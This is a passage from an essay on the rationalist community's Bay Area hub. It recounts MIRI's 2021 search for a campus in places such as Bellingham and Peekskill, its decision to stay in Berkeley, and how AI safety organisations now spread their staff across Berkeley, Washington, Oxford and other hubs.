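MIRI had been weighing a move for several years before the pandemic because of the housing crisis, poor local government, the culture of the Bay Area and the risk that things there would suddenly get much worse. During the pandemic, many of its staff had already left the area, which made a permanent move easier. A MIRI employee commented under mingyuan's post that MIRI was "very seriously considering" moving to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States. Toronto and New Hampshire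 were among the main candidates. The employee said MIRI might well stay, but warned people not to choose where to live on the assumption that it would.

#### What MIRI wanted

On 8 May 2021, a MIRI staff member announced in the LessWrong post *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that MIRI was moving "with high probability" and would probably choose a place within six weeks. After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had narrowed long lists to 30 fairly promising parts of the United States. It hoped to find a campus, or a property it could turn into one, and judged each area on three overlapping questions.

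| Question | What MIRI wanted |
|---|---|
| Is it a good place to think? | Peaceful walks close to nature; a local culture that did not make people feel silly for trying to save the world; buildings it could use soon; at least 20 acres, and ideally 50 or more |
| Would its staff enjoy living there? | A safe, walkable, LGBTQ-friendly city nearby with affordable housing; short commutes; taxes and government unlikely to change sharply |
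| Would other people come? | Good jobs for partners and friends; local people to befriend and recruit; easy travel to and from the Bay Area |

The question about thinking mattered most, but MIRI also wanted restaurants, ride services and an airport nearby. Hardly any property was both secluded and close to all of these. MIRI had heard good things about Madison, Wisconsin, but found nothing suitable for sale there. It also counted being near the Bay Area as an advantage, because the colleagues and possible recruits it hoped to see were still there.

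Its two favourites were towns on opposite coasts, each with a promising property nearby.

| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 90,000 | 24,000 |
| Nearest large city | Seattle, 80–120 minutes by car | New York, 65–75 minutes by train |
| Main attractions | A quiet forest site; a lively town; direct flights to Oakland | New York's variety of people and cultures; forest trails; buildings that needed less work |
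| Main drawbacks | Cloudy winters; few jobs outside services | Lyme disease, which ticks spread; fewer restaurants and shops; high state taxes |

Homes in Bellingham cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. Peekskill appealed to MIRI more for its surroundings. The writer imagined a chain of rationalist communities along the Hudson Valley railway, so that people could choose between city and countryside. MIRI also liked southern New Hampshire, the Austin area and Reno, Nevada, but had not found the right property in any of them.

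The writer gave a 50% chance to MIRI moving to Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar, and a 50% chance to it giving up on a campus and taking ordinary offices in a city such as Reno. That left no chance of staying in Berkeley, perhaps because the writer assumed MIRI would move and was estimating only where. Seven weeks later, MIRI had decided to stay.

#### The objections

A reader who worked at Open Philanthropy, but was writing in a personal capacity, felt "pretty bad" about both favoured locations because they were too far from major cities. The distance could seriously damage MIRI's ability to hire good people, arguably its most important task. Applicants with working partners were the most likely to be put off, because two jobs are much easier to find in a large metropolitan area than in a town of 24,000.

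Remote work might have weakened this objection. One reader thought the objection would matter less at Peekskill if staff could live in New York and take the train against the flow of commuters, especially if they worked from home part of the week. People who had lived outside New York were less optimistic, because an hour to Grand Central could easily become two hours door to door. Another reader thought MIRI might be right to move to the country, but that it had said too little publicly about how the move could harm recruitment and the rationalist community.

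The couple's problem is a common reason for employers to stay in big cities. It counted against a campus in the woods, but it would have favoured Boston or Chicago as much as the Bay Area. MIRI could have addressed it by choosing a large city, but would then have had to give up most of the quiet it wanted.

### The decision to stay

Blake Borgeson, the board member who led the search, announced in a comment that MIRI added to the post on 28 June 2021 that MIRI would not leave the Bay Area "unless a new impetus comes along". Timelines puts the decision in July, which is slightly too late. His main reason was uncertainty about strategy. MIRI had become less sure what it would be doing in two or five years, and did not want to pay a large moving cost based on a guess.

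Borgeson treated the drawbacks of the two towns as secondary. Bellingham had come to seem too isolated for MIRI, and its dark winters had become a greater concern. One person who expected to move had estimated around a 40% chance of giving up within a year or two because of severe seasonal depression. The Peekskill area had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, and the risk of disability was perhaps high enough to rule it out. MIRI was still investigating this when it ended the search.

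The main reason makes sense. A campus suits an organisation whose researchers need to walk in the woods and think together for years. If MIRI expected to remain that kind of organisation, many years of use could justify buying the land and disrupting its work. If it might change, it was better to wait, even if the campus looked better than Berkeley at the time. MIRI did change in 2023, when it turned much of its effort to public communication. It later set up a team to work on AI governance, and a forest near the Canadian border would have been a poor base for that work.

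But MIRI had been uncertain about its strategy before June. It said so in the December 2020 update that announced it was thinking of leaving, and in May it still expected to move. It may have become more uncertain over those months, or only gradually realized what the uncertainty meant for buying land. The secondary reasons may also have mattered more than their place in Borgeson's account implies. MIRI might have accepted the risk if either town had been clearly excellent.

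### How far this tests the hub

MIRI's main reason for staying, uncertainty about its future, is not evidence that the hub was too strong for even its oldest organisation to leave. An organisation in Phoenix or Atlanta that was equally unsure of its future would also have hesitated to pay for a move, so moving costs alone count as path dependence only in a weak sense.

Isolation is better evidence of the hub's pull, because MIRI would have been isolated from, among others, its friends and collaborators in Berkeley. Some of them also wanted to stay near MIRI. A member of the LessWrong team wrote in 2020 that he would "massively prefer" to move with MIRI and CFAR rather than away from them, both personally and for the team. In 2021, MIRI's location still mattered to at least some people who didn't work there. In the discussion of Bellingham and Peekskill, one reader who was about to choose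 where to live wanted to know MIRI's decision, ideally that week, in case it affected the choice.

It probably mattered much less to most of the others. One group of housemates went through the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. More would surely have followed it to Boston, where they could find work, but the low number suggests the community no longer depended on its first institution. If MIRI had left, most people would probably have stayed with their friends and jobs, and Berkeley would have remained a hub.

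This is a guess, because MIRI did not move. The wider community never voted on a destination or collected signatures, so although 300 people did not organise a move under unusually favourable conditions, they might have been able to. Some of them did not want to leave. The person who wrote the main reply thought the Bay Area was better for the community's purposes, so at least that person had a reason to stay besides the difficulty of coordinating a move.

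Although MIRI decided to stay in Berkeley, Borgeson said that over the next year it would experiment with putting less emphasis on its base there. He expected some staff to live and work elsewhere.

### Where MIRI's staff work now

MIRI still describes itself as based in Berkeley, though not all the jobs it advertises are there. Late in 2025, *MIRI Comms is hiring* sought two to eight communications staff, who could work remotely, in Berkeley or a mixture of the two. The *Technical Governance Researcher* listing describes an in-office job in Berkeley. For a policy adviser to brief government offices, MIRI preferred someone who would work in an office in Washington, DC.

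The governance team's training follows the same pattern. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) described an eight-week research fellowship for early 2026 that was remote by default. Fellows would spend the first week together in Berkeley, with paid flights and housing, and those who lived nearby could use the office throughout. A fellow who goes home after one week has far less chance to settle in California than the Visiting Fellows of 2009 had.

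MIRI's job advertisements show that it can now hire someone who doesn't intend to move to Berkeley. They don't show what share of its staff works there, because they only give locations for new hires.

### Rival hubs since 2020

No place proposed in the 2020 debate has replaced Berkeley. Other cities have gained offices alongside it, mostly for work that benefits from being there. The reason is clearest in Washington, where legislators and officials work. GovAI, which researches AI policy, was setting up an office there in 2026 (GovAI, *DC Chief of Staff*). ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on what it calls runaway machine intelligence, chose the city for one of its first American hires (ControlAI, *Policy Advisor*).

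Some research groups now use more than one hub. Forethought's job listing *(Senior) Research Fellow* offers a choice of working in Oxford, in Berkeley or remotely, though Forethought would especially like people who can use one of the offices. FAR.AI, which runs the FAR Labs workspace in Berkeley, lists its jobs in *Research Scientist* as in-person there or in Singapore, and can hire remotely in most countries. For applicants who can't get an American visa, the option to work outside the United States may matter more than comparisons of rent and weather.

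Attempts to start a hub from nothing have been less successful. In early 2022 many effective altruists were living temporarily in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. This quickly showed that people would move for a good enough reason, but the reason disappeared when FTX collapsed. The Manchester project had run into trouble before the pandemic. Under mingyuan's post, another reader offered $100,000, if enough people were interested, towards a new community in the least populous county in Wyoming, where 2,200 acres were for sale for $1 million. Someone replied that the nearest city for anyone with unusual tastes was probably Denver, more than three and a half hours' drive away.

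The most modest proposal came from two AI safety researchers who shared a house in Reno and had a spare room to rent for $400 a month. They hoped to rent it to another researcher, then add a second house and gradually build a community, much as some of Berkeley's group houses had started. In September 2021 they reported that the room was still available and that they had not been trying very hard.
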